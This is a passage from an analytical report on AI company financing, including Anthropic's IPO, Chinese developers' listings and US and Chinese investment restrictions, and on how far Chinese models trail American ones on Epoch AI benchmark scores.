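| New shares from Anthropic | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | $79.4 billion |
| Shares from the seven co-founders | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Extra new shares for the underwriters | 147 million | $12.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Private placement with seven technology companies | 313.25 million | $26.0 billion | $119.5 billion |

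The $107.3 billion in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* covers the original offering and the private placement, but not the extra shares, which the underwriters (the banks that manage a listing) had not yet bought. Underwriters usually have an option to buy more shares at the offer price, and they tend to use it when the market price stays higher. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its underwriters had used the option in full. Excluding the co-founders' part, the company received about $117.6 billion before fees, based on the figures in Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). The extra shares alone would cover about two more months of the compute payments due in the coming year.

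Almost half of the $26 billion private placement was money that Anthropic could already expect under earlier agreements. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of shares, AMD bought $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron bought $1 billion each, and the chipmaker TSMC bought $500 million. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that Google's purchase reduces what it still owed under an earlier funding agreement, and that AMD's also counts towards an earlier commitment. Adding the placement to the totals announced for those agreements would therefore count some of the money twice.

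Anthropic's valuation varies for similar reasons. At the offer price, the existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and the "fully diluted" figure was about $1.5 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The diluted figure also counts shares promised to staff and others but not yet issued. The shares opened at $111.50, which led to headlines about a $2 trillion company, and closed the first day at $97. They fell another 8.5% the next day.

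Hindustan Times calls Anthropic the first frontier laboratory to list. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* calls Z.ai the first listed company to make large language models. The two descriptions conflict only if Z.ai's models were close enough to the best in January to count as frontier models.

### Routes to a listing

Disclosure is the main hurdle for a company of Anthropic's size listing on Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A confidential draft lets a company respond to the SEC's objections before competitors can read its accounts. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and could not start presenting the offering to investors until 10 November, according to FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* (2026). By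 then its June accounts were about to become too old, so it had to add third-quarter results. Trading began on 19 November, less than six months after the confidential draft.

Under Hong Kong's ordinary listing rules, a company needs a record of profits or substantial revenue, which few AI start-ups can show. In 2023 the exchange added Chapter 18C for companies in advanced fields, including AI. The chapter originally required a valuation of at least HK$6 billion for companies with annual revenue of HK$250 million or more, and at least HK$10 billion for those with less. It also required heavy research spending and backing from experienced investors. The exchange later lowered both valuation thresholds. Z.ai's valuation of HK$51.8 billion was far above even the original thresholds, so a developer like it would easily have met the valuation test.

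A Chinese company that wants to list in Hong Kong also needs approval from the mainland regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission. China Money Network notes that this approval is especially important in strategic sectors. A Hong Kong listing by Moonshot would therefore still depend on a decision in Beijing.

The STAR Market is the Shanghai exchange's board for science and technology companies, and it accepts some that have never made a profit. A mainland listing starts with a period of "guidance", in which an investment bank prepares the company for the regulator's requirements. MiniMax signed its guidance agreement at the end of May, less than five months after listing in Hong Kong, and Z.ai had already begun preparing for the STAR Market. China Daily links both plans to the rising cost of computing power, training and expansion abroad. Asked about profits, MiniMax's chief executive,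 Yan Junjie, told a reporter that the industry's main task was still to speed up development.

DeepSeek has chosen Shanghai as well. It hired the state-owned investment bank Citic Securities and hopes to list early in 2027, according to Mint, though China Money Network gave the second quarter as the earliest date. Mainland exchanges offer plenty of domestic money but limited access to foreign investors, whereas Hong Kong attracts buyers from around the world. Companies that the government regards as national champions usually list on the mainland first. Limited access to foreign buyers may not matter much to DeepSeek, which filled its last round with Chinese investors.

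### When investors pull back

Z.ai's shares rose 2,000% in less than six months and then fell by more than 85% from their June peak, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). If the rise is measured from the offer price, the company's value went from $6.7 billion to about $140 billion and then to $21 billion or less, so someone who bought at the listing could still have had up to three times their money.

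These swings affect how much a developer can raise by selling new shares, but they do not directly change how much cash it already has, because investors are mostly trading existing shares with each other. At the beginning of June, MiniMax's shares were worth HK$263.5 billion in total, or about HK$840 each if the number of shares was the same as just before its July sale. In that sale it received only about HK$268 for each new share, raising HK$9.54 billion. The same shares would have raised around HK$30 billion at the early June price. Even so, MiniMax was wise not to wait, because by November its shares were trading below their January issue price.

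A competitor's progress can also make it harder for a company to raise money. In September DeepSeek released a cheap model called V4.1 Flash, and shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell. The Straits Times describes a widely shared chart of a "DeepSeek death zone", where companies struggle to survive unless they offer better performance or lower prices. A developer that plans to sell shares therefore has a financial reason to release an impressive model before its competitors do. This pressure is strongest between companies that seek the same investors, and all three companies here were Chinese.

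Investors had begun selling AI shares before Anthropic's listing, though the listing may have made matters worse. The Business Times describes it as a catalyst for heavy selling of AI shares, especially in Asia. The Nasdaq 100 fell 4.4% in the week before Anthropic's shares began trading. Prothom Alo attributes the earlier losses to worries about high valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure, and to the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's main share index, the CSI 300, had already dropped 8.5% in October, its worst month in more than ten years.

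Fund managers disagree about what this means for the next listings. Kieron Poon of Aberdeen Investments told The Business Times that a publicly traded market leader gives investors a benchmark for valuing other developers. Thea Jamison of Change Global Investment does not expect enthusiasm for Chinese listings to return until the market improves. They could both be right, since a benchmark can help investors agree on a price even when that price is low.

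The Chinese authorities can also close the market to new listings. The Financial Times reported on 3 November that the securities regulator had informally told investment banks to pause listings and had suspended large share sales by existing shareholders. The report relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to The Straits Times' *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs*. The report is plausible, though, because Chinese policymakers have slowed listings in weak markets before to stop new shares from drawing money away from existing ones, as Lianhe Zaobao's *英媒：中国监管机构要求投行暂停推进企业IPO* explains. Companies had already raised more than 292 billion yuan from Chinese listings in 2026, the most since 2023.

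A long pause would interfere with DeepSeek's plan to list in Shanghai and with the second listings that MiniMax and Z.ai want there. It would probably hurt DeepSeek least, because it has just raised $15 billion. Anthropic could decide for itself whether to sell shares in a falling market, and it received orders for nearly seven times the number on offer. Chinese developers have to satisfy investors and also depend on the regulator considering the market strong enough.

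### American limits on investing in Chinese AI

The United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI developers since 2 January 2025. The Outbound Investment Security Program, which the Treasury Department runs, currently sorts these investments into three groups:

- Prohibited: the Chinese company develops AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or trains a model with a very large amount of compute (generally more than 10^25 operations).
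- Notifiable: the company's AI has certain other sensitive uses, or its training passes a lower compute threshold. An American may invest but must tell the Treasury.
- Unrestricted: all other AI investments.

Investors have to work out for themselves which group a deal belongs to, because the Treasury does not review deals individually, and they risk a penalty if they get it wrong. The first penalty came in October 2026. The parent company of Plug and Play, a Silicon Valley start-up accelerator, had to pay $200,000 because a Chinese fund it controlled failed to report a stake of about $90,000 in a Shanghai robotics company, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The fine was more than twice the investment, which is a strong warning to small investors, but $200,000 would mean little to a fund putting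 billions into a frontier developer.

The US Treasury received roughly 100 notifications covering both chips and AI in about 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is fewer than five a month, which may mean that the rules discouraged investors, that investors had already lost interest in China or that some did not report their deals.

Congress put the programme into law on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The act gives the Treasury until 13 March 2027 to issue final regulations. As of 5 December 2026, the Treasury had published only a proposal, open for public comment until 7 December, and the existing rules still applied.

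The proposal is much stricter than the current rules. It would ban covered American investments in any Chinese company that develops any AI system, whatever the system's purpose, with no compute threshold and no option of notifying the Treasury instead. The ban is not limited to advanced systems, although the text calls AI "super intelligence", a term that an executive order of September 2026 directed agencies to use. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) concludes that the ban would probably cover most China-based companies with an AI product, including those that build on another company's model. The Treasury argues that no single measure can now separate advanced models from others and that a system's uses have become harder to isolate.

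Congress did not require a ban this broad, so the Treasury could still narrow it in the final version. The act lets the Treasury set technical limits for both prohibited and notifiable AI, as K&L Gates notes in *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, had expected the new regulations to differ little from the old ones.

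#### The exception for listed shares

Americans may buy publicly traded shares in Chinese AI companies under an exception that the proposal keeps. An American fund could buy Z.ai or MiniMax shares on the Hong Kong exchange, but under the proposed rules it could not have joined DeepSeek's private round. The fund would lose the exception if it received more than a minority shareholder's usual rights. According to Egan and colleagues, a right to appoint a director would disqualify it, but a right to nominate one would not if other shareholders with similar stakes have the same right.

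The exception covers more than buying shares from another investor, which gives the developer no money. Treasury guidance from December 2025 also allows Americans to buy new shares from a listed company if they are of the same class as shares that already trade. MiniMax was already listed when it sold new shares in July. American buyers could therefore, in principle, supply a Chinese developer with cash for chips and researchers once it has listed, though they could not have done so a year earlier. It is less clear whether the exception covers a fund that commits to buy before a first listing, because those shares do not yet trade.

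Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) describes a new exemption that would let American banks acting as underwriters hold shares temporarily while they manage a Chinese company's listing.

The exception for listed shares fits the reasoning behind the rules. The Treasury says it is concerned with investments that bring "both capital and intangible benefits". A venture capital firm may bring advice, contacts and help with hiring, while a pension fund that owns 0.1% of a listed company brings only money. In *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Congressional Research Service nevertheless asks whether passive American investment might still help Chinese companies develop technology with military uses. That depends on what the companies lack. Z.ai and MiniMax already have capable researchers and listed because they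 needed money, so the exception allows the kind of help they are most likely to want.

The broader ban would therefore make a listing more valuable to a Chinese developer, because listing would be its main way to reach American investors. It would also make developers more dependent on the stock market. A start-up that could not list during a slump, and could not take American money privately, would have to rely on Chinese investors, Gulf funds and the Chinese state.

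### Chinese limits on American money

China has also been restricting American investment in its technology companies. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other agencies told several private technology companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and it describes instructions to particular companies, so other Chinese AI developers may not face the same restriction.

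The immediate cause was Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents whose founders started it in China and later moved it to Singapore. From Beijing's point of view, the deal gave an American competitor a team and a product that China had helped to produce. Other start-ups might leave the same way, because a company with American investors and a legal home outside China is easier to sell to an American buyer than one with neither.

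The same concern may help to explain why Chinese developers are moving their legal seats back to mainland China. StepFun had decided to do so before it halted its listing plans, and Moonshot has reportedly been doing the same. The move puts the parent company directly under Chinese law and makes it harder to sell the company abroad without official consent. It could also help the developers commercially by making a mainland listing simpler.

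Moonshot would lose little access to American capital by moving, because under the Treasury's proposal an offshore company run mainly from China could count as Chinese anyway. According to Holland & Knight, the test would consider where a company does most of its business, where its managers direct it and who controls it. A legal address in the Cayman Islands would no longer do much to help an American investor fund a developer in Beijing.

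An American venture firm that wanted to invest in Moonshot would therefore need China's permission and, if the proposal becomes final, could not invest even with that permission. Congress wrote the COINS Act to keep American capital from supporting China's military, surveillance and human rights abuses, while Beijing appears worried about losing companies and technology. Neither reason depends on believing that one country must be first to build decisive AI.

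It is unclear how much these limits have harmed Chinese developers so far. DeepSeek and Moonshot both raised money at sharply higher valuations after the April instructions, which suggests that domestic investors could replace most of the money Americans might have offered. But enthusiasm for AI was high at the time. Losing American investors would probably hurt more in a weak market, when companies have fewer other investors to turn to.

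### What state money buys

DeepSeek's first funding round is the clearest example of the Chinese state investing on special terms. The national AI fund was the only investor that kept both its voting rights and its freedom to sell its shares, but it bought less than 0.3% of the company, at a valuation of over $50 billion.

A stake that small cannot outvote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The fund may have wanted the information a voting shareholder receives, or a formal place in discussions about the company's future. It may also have refused terms it considered unsuitable for public money. The government hardly needed the shares for control, because it can delay a developer's listing or tell the developer to refuse foreign capital without owning any of it.

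DeepSeek did not need the cash either. Liang invested twenty times as much as the fund, and investors later offered far more than the company first asked for. Official support was probably worth more to DeepSeek than the money. A company that hopes to list in Shanghai benefits from having a state fund as a shareholder, especially when the regulator may be deciding which listings can go ahead.

State backing may also align developers more closely with industrial policy. DeepSeek is spending on domestic computing infrastructure and working with Huawei to move more of its training to Chinese chips, although Mint reports that it still depends on Nvidia for the most complex work. Chinese policymakers want this shift to domestic chips, but American export controls also give DeepSeek a reason to make it, so its use of Huawei chips is poor evidence that the state fund influenced it.

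The state's share of DeepSeek's funding has reportedly grown from about 2% of the first round to 27% of the second. The latter would be around $4 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of computing power. Some of it may come from state-controlled companies with commercial reasons to invest. China Mobile and China Telecom, for instance, sell cloud computing and could gain a large customer, much as Google and Nvidia can by investing in Anthropic.

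The reported terms of the first round cover votes and the right to sell shares. They do not cover safety tests or the timing of releases, so there is no sign that the fund used its position to make DeepSeek either faster or more careful. The terms do affect how far ahead each investor must think about the company's future. The commercial investors have to hold their shares until about the middle of 2031, but the state fund could sell soon after a listing if the regulator was allowing large shareholders to sell at the time.

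## Does more money mean faster progress?

Investors who agreed to leave their money in DeepSeek for five years are presumably betting that money will buy better models, which past results only partly support. American developers have had many times more money and compute than Chinese developers for years, yet the best Chinese models are usually less than a year behind the best American ones.

### Money and compute in each country

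The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). The 2025 edition counted $109.1 billion for the United States and $9.3 billion for China in 2024, or about twelve to one. These totals cover outside investment in AI companies. They leave out what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own profits, and probably much of what Chinese government funds invest.

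Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Alibaba, one of China's largest spenders, said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon plans to spend about four times that in 2026 alone, though its budget also covers warehouses.

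Compute is closer than money to what a developer needs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These shares show where the chips are, which differs somewhat from who uses them because Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad.

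| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Share of AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Notable models in Stanford's 2026 edition | 50 | 30 |
| Best score on Epoch AI's index, mid-August 2026 | 162.5 | 157.3 |

### Turning points into months

The score in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which psychologists also use to score exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and a model's expected score on it is:

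1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI fits capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (a) to all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150, which determines every other score on the scale.

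Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The figure is the slope of a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out. It gives a simple rule for converting a gap in points into time:

months behind = 12 × points behind ÷ 14

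Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the highest score of any Chinese model in Epoch AI's data to mid-August 2026, at 157.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 162.5, which is 5.2 points higher. A 7-point gap amounts to about six months, so K3 was about four and a half months behind. This estimate is quite uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The gap could therefore be anywhere from two and a half to six and a half months, even assuming Fable 5's score is exact.

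The gap is similar when measured by release dates. The first American model to score at least as high as K3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, 19 weeks before K3. Using an earlier, lower estimate of K3's score, scaling01 put the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The rule worked much less well in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. That put K3 almost 17 points behind, which the rule converts to 14 months, but only eight months had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro. The American frontier had gained 11.5 points in five months, about twice what the trend predicted, so each month of delay now corresponded to more points. The comparison also exaggerates the gap because Moonshot had released a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October.

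Small errors in the scores can also change the estimated lag by months. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 155.18. OpenAI had released a model that scored 155.07 in December 2025 and one that scored 156.22 in February 2026. DeepSeek was therefore about six months behind the first American model to beat its score, but eight months behind a model that scored 0.11 points lower. Epoch AI also recalculates its scores as new results arrive. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 differs by almost two points between two editions, and two points correspond to nearly two months.

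A more basic problem is that "behind" has two meanings. The figures so far measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forecaster might care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match it in March 2027. That 11-month gap is about twice as long as the backward-looking one, but it is less certain because the forecast depends on both countries' trends continuing.

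Release dates can also be a misleading measure of the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. If American developers test their models for longer before release than Chinese developers do, as scaling01 believes, their lead is larger than the gap between release dates.

### Other measures of the gap

Epoch AI analysed models from 2023 to the end of 2025 and found that every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

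The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar figure when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the leading American systems and found that it did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. An American agency might have reasons to find a comfortable lead, but Epoch AI's scores give almost the same result. The first American model to beat V4 Pro's April score was GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier.

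American policymakers and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated K3's release in July as a sign that this lead might be gone. Epoch AI's scores suggest the gap narrowed more slowly, from an average of seven months before 2026 to about four and a half months for K3. Fable 5.2 has since widened it again.

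The gap sounds much smaller in the 2026 edition of Stanford's report, which put the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one. The comparison uses ratings from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. A percentage difference between such ratings means little, because the scale has no natural zero. In Arena's ranking for website code, for example, K3 had 1,679 points and Fable 5 had 1,631, according to The Decoder. That is a 2.9% lead for the Chinese model, and on Arena's usual scale it means voters would choose K3's work about 57% of the time. Voters may also fail to notice differences that matter to a mathematician or a hacker.

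K3 was far behind the top American models on harder tests. The Decoder reports that it solved about 39% of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% in a joint American and British government test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Low scores on cyberattack tests can be deliberate. Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of K3.1 Pro, according to Inc. Russia.

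The best Chinese model of the summer was ahead in one skill, a few months behind on average and much further behind in others. Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the average gap for most of 2026, but it doesn't apply to every skill.

### Why the gap is not two years

If compute were all that mattered, we would expect China to be further behind. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. The United States has seven times as much compute as China, which is a little under three doublings, so China would be about 25 months behind. The measured gap is less than a third of that. This calculation is crude because it assumes that compute grows at the same rate in both countries and that developers in each country get the same share of it. But only large errors would reduce the gap from 25 months to six.

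Comparing individual developers makes the link between money and results look weaker still.

| Developer | Best model by mid-August 2026 | Score | Months behind, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
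| SpaceX/xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 12.6 |

The scores of the six developers from Moonshot to Meta are so close that their order could easily be due to measurement error. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026 and can buy any chip Nvidia sells, yet it scored the same as DeepSeek, which had taken its first outside money two months earlier. Alphabet, whose budget is even larger, was level with Moonshot.

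The two Chinese companies that listed in January are easier to compare because they raised similar sums in the same month and faced the same export controls. Z.ai's best score rose by 8 points between December 2025 and June 2026, while MiniMax's rose by 1 point between February and June. MiniMax also makes video tools and companion apps and may have spent its money on those, and its scores have wide margins of error. Still, the amount raised would have been a poor predictor of which company would improve faster.

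### Cheaper methods and published research

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek used about a fifth as many to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and R1 scored almost 14 points higher. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is 5 × 10^26 operations, about 120 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored only 2.4 points higher.

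These estimates cover training the model but exclude the failed experiments from which a developer learned what to train. A follower can skip many of those experiments because it can see from the leader's product what works. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and published papers let it skip still more. scaling01 lists this as one reason that catching up is easier than leading.

Export controls may have pushed Chinese researchers further towards saving compute. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied policy documents, model releases, scientific papers and activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently. Chinese developers also made more copies of language-model projects to work on around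 major American policy announcements. The average rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States.

These are correlations, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge in their wording. Chinese companies might have turned to cheap, open models anyway, because these are a good way for a newcomer to win users. The timing is consistent with a response to the controls, but it doesn't rule out this other explanation.

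Better methods are probably the largest part of the explanation for the small gap between American and Chinese developers, but they cannot be all of it, because American developers read the same papers and can apply the same savings to far more chips. Shared methods explain why Chinese developers keep improving, but they explain the small gap only if the returns to extra compute diminish quickly, or if Chinese developers get something from American developers without giving the same in return.

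### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, would be such a one-way benefit. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is indeed common, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

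Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the official's view supports tighter restrictions and the insiders' view gives Chinese engineers more credit.

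Kimi K3 provides some evidence for the insiders. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably Fable in particular, but that this falls far short of explaining K3's performance. K3 was the largest open-weight model at its release, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and a model of that size should be better than its predecessors. Its preliminary index score was also in line with the existing trend for Chinese models, whereas a sudden gain from copying Fable should have put it above that trend.

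K3's mix of strengths and weaknesses supports the same conclusion. If Moonshot could simply copy Fable's abilities, it would hardly have left K3 50 percentage points behind in difficult mathematics. And K3's lead over Fable in website code must have come at least partly from Moonshot's own work, because imitation alone does not usually make a model better than the one it imitates.

The case that distillation has a large effect rests mostly on timing. scaling01 found that between August and October 2025, leading Chinese developers began to improve faster than American ones on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That would be surprising given their smaller budgets, and large-scale distillation could explain it. But scaling01 does not consider this a good estimate and offers other explanations, including a lucky period and the choice to look only at the two fastest-growing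 Chinese developers. If distillation had been going on for years, it might also have contributed to the trend itself, and Mowshowitz's comparison with the trend would not capture that contribution.

Distillation probably accounts for some of the difference between 25 months and six, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. If American developers managed to block distillation, that would be a clean test of its effect. If the official is right, the gap should then grow within a release or two.

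### Benchmarks that flatter the follower

A developer that is short of compute has good reason to focus on the skills that famous benchmarks test. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of them. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, while none tested cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. Mowshowitz adds that Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, which let K3 generate far more text than its competitors usually do in similar tests. Mowshowitz estimates that K3 is at least four months behind and guesses that the gap is six months.

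Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of the questions, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. K3 had ranked third on the old version, and scaling01 estimated that it was only about a month and a half behind. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of that drop may reflect the new questions, but American developers had also released stronger models in the meantime.

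Benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' abilities can explain headlines about parity. They are a weaker explanation for a gap of four to eight months, because CAISI used private tests and still put DeepSeek only eight months behind, much less than the predicted 25 months.

### Money spent on customers

American spending totals also overstate how much goes into improving models. Amazon's data centres run software for shops, banks and video services as well as Claude. Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of answering customers' requests, and the company has far more customers than any Chinese start-up. A developer could double its spending to serve twice as many users without training any new models.

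Chinese developers avoid part of this cost when they publish their weights, because other companies can run the models on their own hardware, but they also give up much of the income. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (chunks of text) that a customer sends and $10 per million that the model writes, while Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Inc. Russia. Apparently, a lead of a few months is enough for Anthropic to charge five times as much.

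Money can help developers build better models, but better models also attract money, which complicates any comparison between funding and progress. Anthropic's largest funding rounds came after customers had adopted Claude. A plot of capital against capability would put Anthropic at the top of both, but it wouldn't show which came first.

### DeepSeek: short of chips or short of money?

Until 2026, DeepSeek relied on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang Wenfeng co-founded. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. He turned away outside investors for two more years, which makes his statement more believable than it would be from someone raising money at the time. Still, a founder who does not want outside investors would naturally play down the need for them.

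DeepSeek fell further behind while it had neither outside capital nor unrestricted access to chips. In January 2025, R1 scored 3 points below OpenAI's best model, and in April 2026, V4 Pro was more than 12 points below. Over that period, DeepSeek improved by about 7.6 points a year, roughly half as fast as the American frontier. The lack of capital, the limited access to chips or the difficulty of moving some of its work to Huawei's chips could have caused this.

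DeepSeek then gained 6 points in under four months, between April and August 2026. Its first outside funding closed in June, but despite the timing, the money probably didn't cause the gain. A developer can hardly raise money in June, obtain thousands of chips, train a new model and release it by 13 August, so DeepSeek must have had most of what it needed before the money arrived. If the $15 billion it raised by October makes a difference, the effect should appear in its 2027 models.

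Chips and money are also harder to separate than Liang's remark suggests. Export controls make compute scarce, which raises its price. A Chinese developer with enough money can rent foreign chips where the rules allow it, buy more of the weaker domestic ones, or pay a smuggler. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If smuggled servers become more expensive, a developer that relies on them must raise more money to obtain the same compute. A large funding round could then be a result of the controls rather than a sign that the developer is about to speed up.

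### Separating capital from export controls

Google DeepMind is not restricted by American export controls and has one of the world's richest parent companies, so its account of its progress is useful. In October 2026 it said that its internal measure of capability had been rising steadily and that its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend. It credited this to more compute and more organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is direct testimony that money can buy faster progress, but it comes from a company explaining its own success, and the explanation shifted within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, The News International reports.

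Google ranked level with Moonshot in the summer, but that is weak evidence of whether Google spent its money well. Data centres take years to build, so judging spending by one day's ranking means comparing this year's models with budgets that developers set some time ago.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese developers is the wrong measure of how much money speeds up AI. Suppose American developers doubled their spending and moved ahead twice as fast. If Chinese developers could learn from each new model within six months, they would move twice as fast too, and the gap would still be six months. One would therefore expect a small, stable gap whether American money drove progress in both countries or money hardly mattered.

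The correlations support three weaker conclusions. Large amounts of capital seem necessary to lead, since every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 came from the better-funded country. They are clearly not sufficient, as Meta's position in August suggests. A developer can also stay within a year of the frontier on a small fraction of the leaders' money, at least while the leaders release models that others can study.

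To isolate the effect of capital, researchers would need cases in which a developer's money changes but its access to chips does not. DeepSeek's October funding round comes close, although the American rule of 16 November on renting chips abroad will make its effect harder to isolate. The rule allows the opposite test, because it cuts Chinese developers' access to compute without taking any of their money. It should hurt those that train overseas more than those that own chips in China. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which had been expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot's releases could come 12 months or more apart, up from six. If these well-funded companies slow down while DeepSeek, which has domestic data centres, keeps its pace, the case that chips matter more than money will be much stronger. Researchers would still need to know how much compute each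 company lost, what it paid for replacements and how much of its remaining compute it used for research, but none of the three publishes those figures.

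## What developers say about the race

Developers publish few figures on how they use their compute, but they write at length to governments about why they need more. American companies often argue that China will overtake the United States unless the companies get what they ask for, even when two of them ask for opposite things. Chinese developers and officials also talk about competition, but more often in terms of self-reliance and economic growth.

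### How the argument spread

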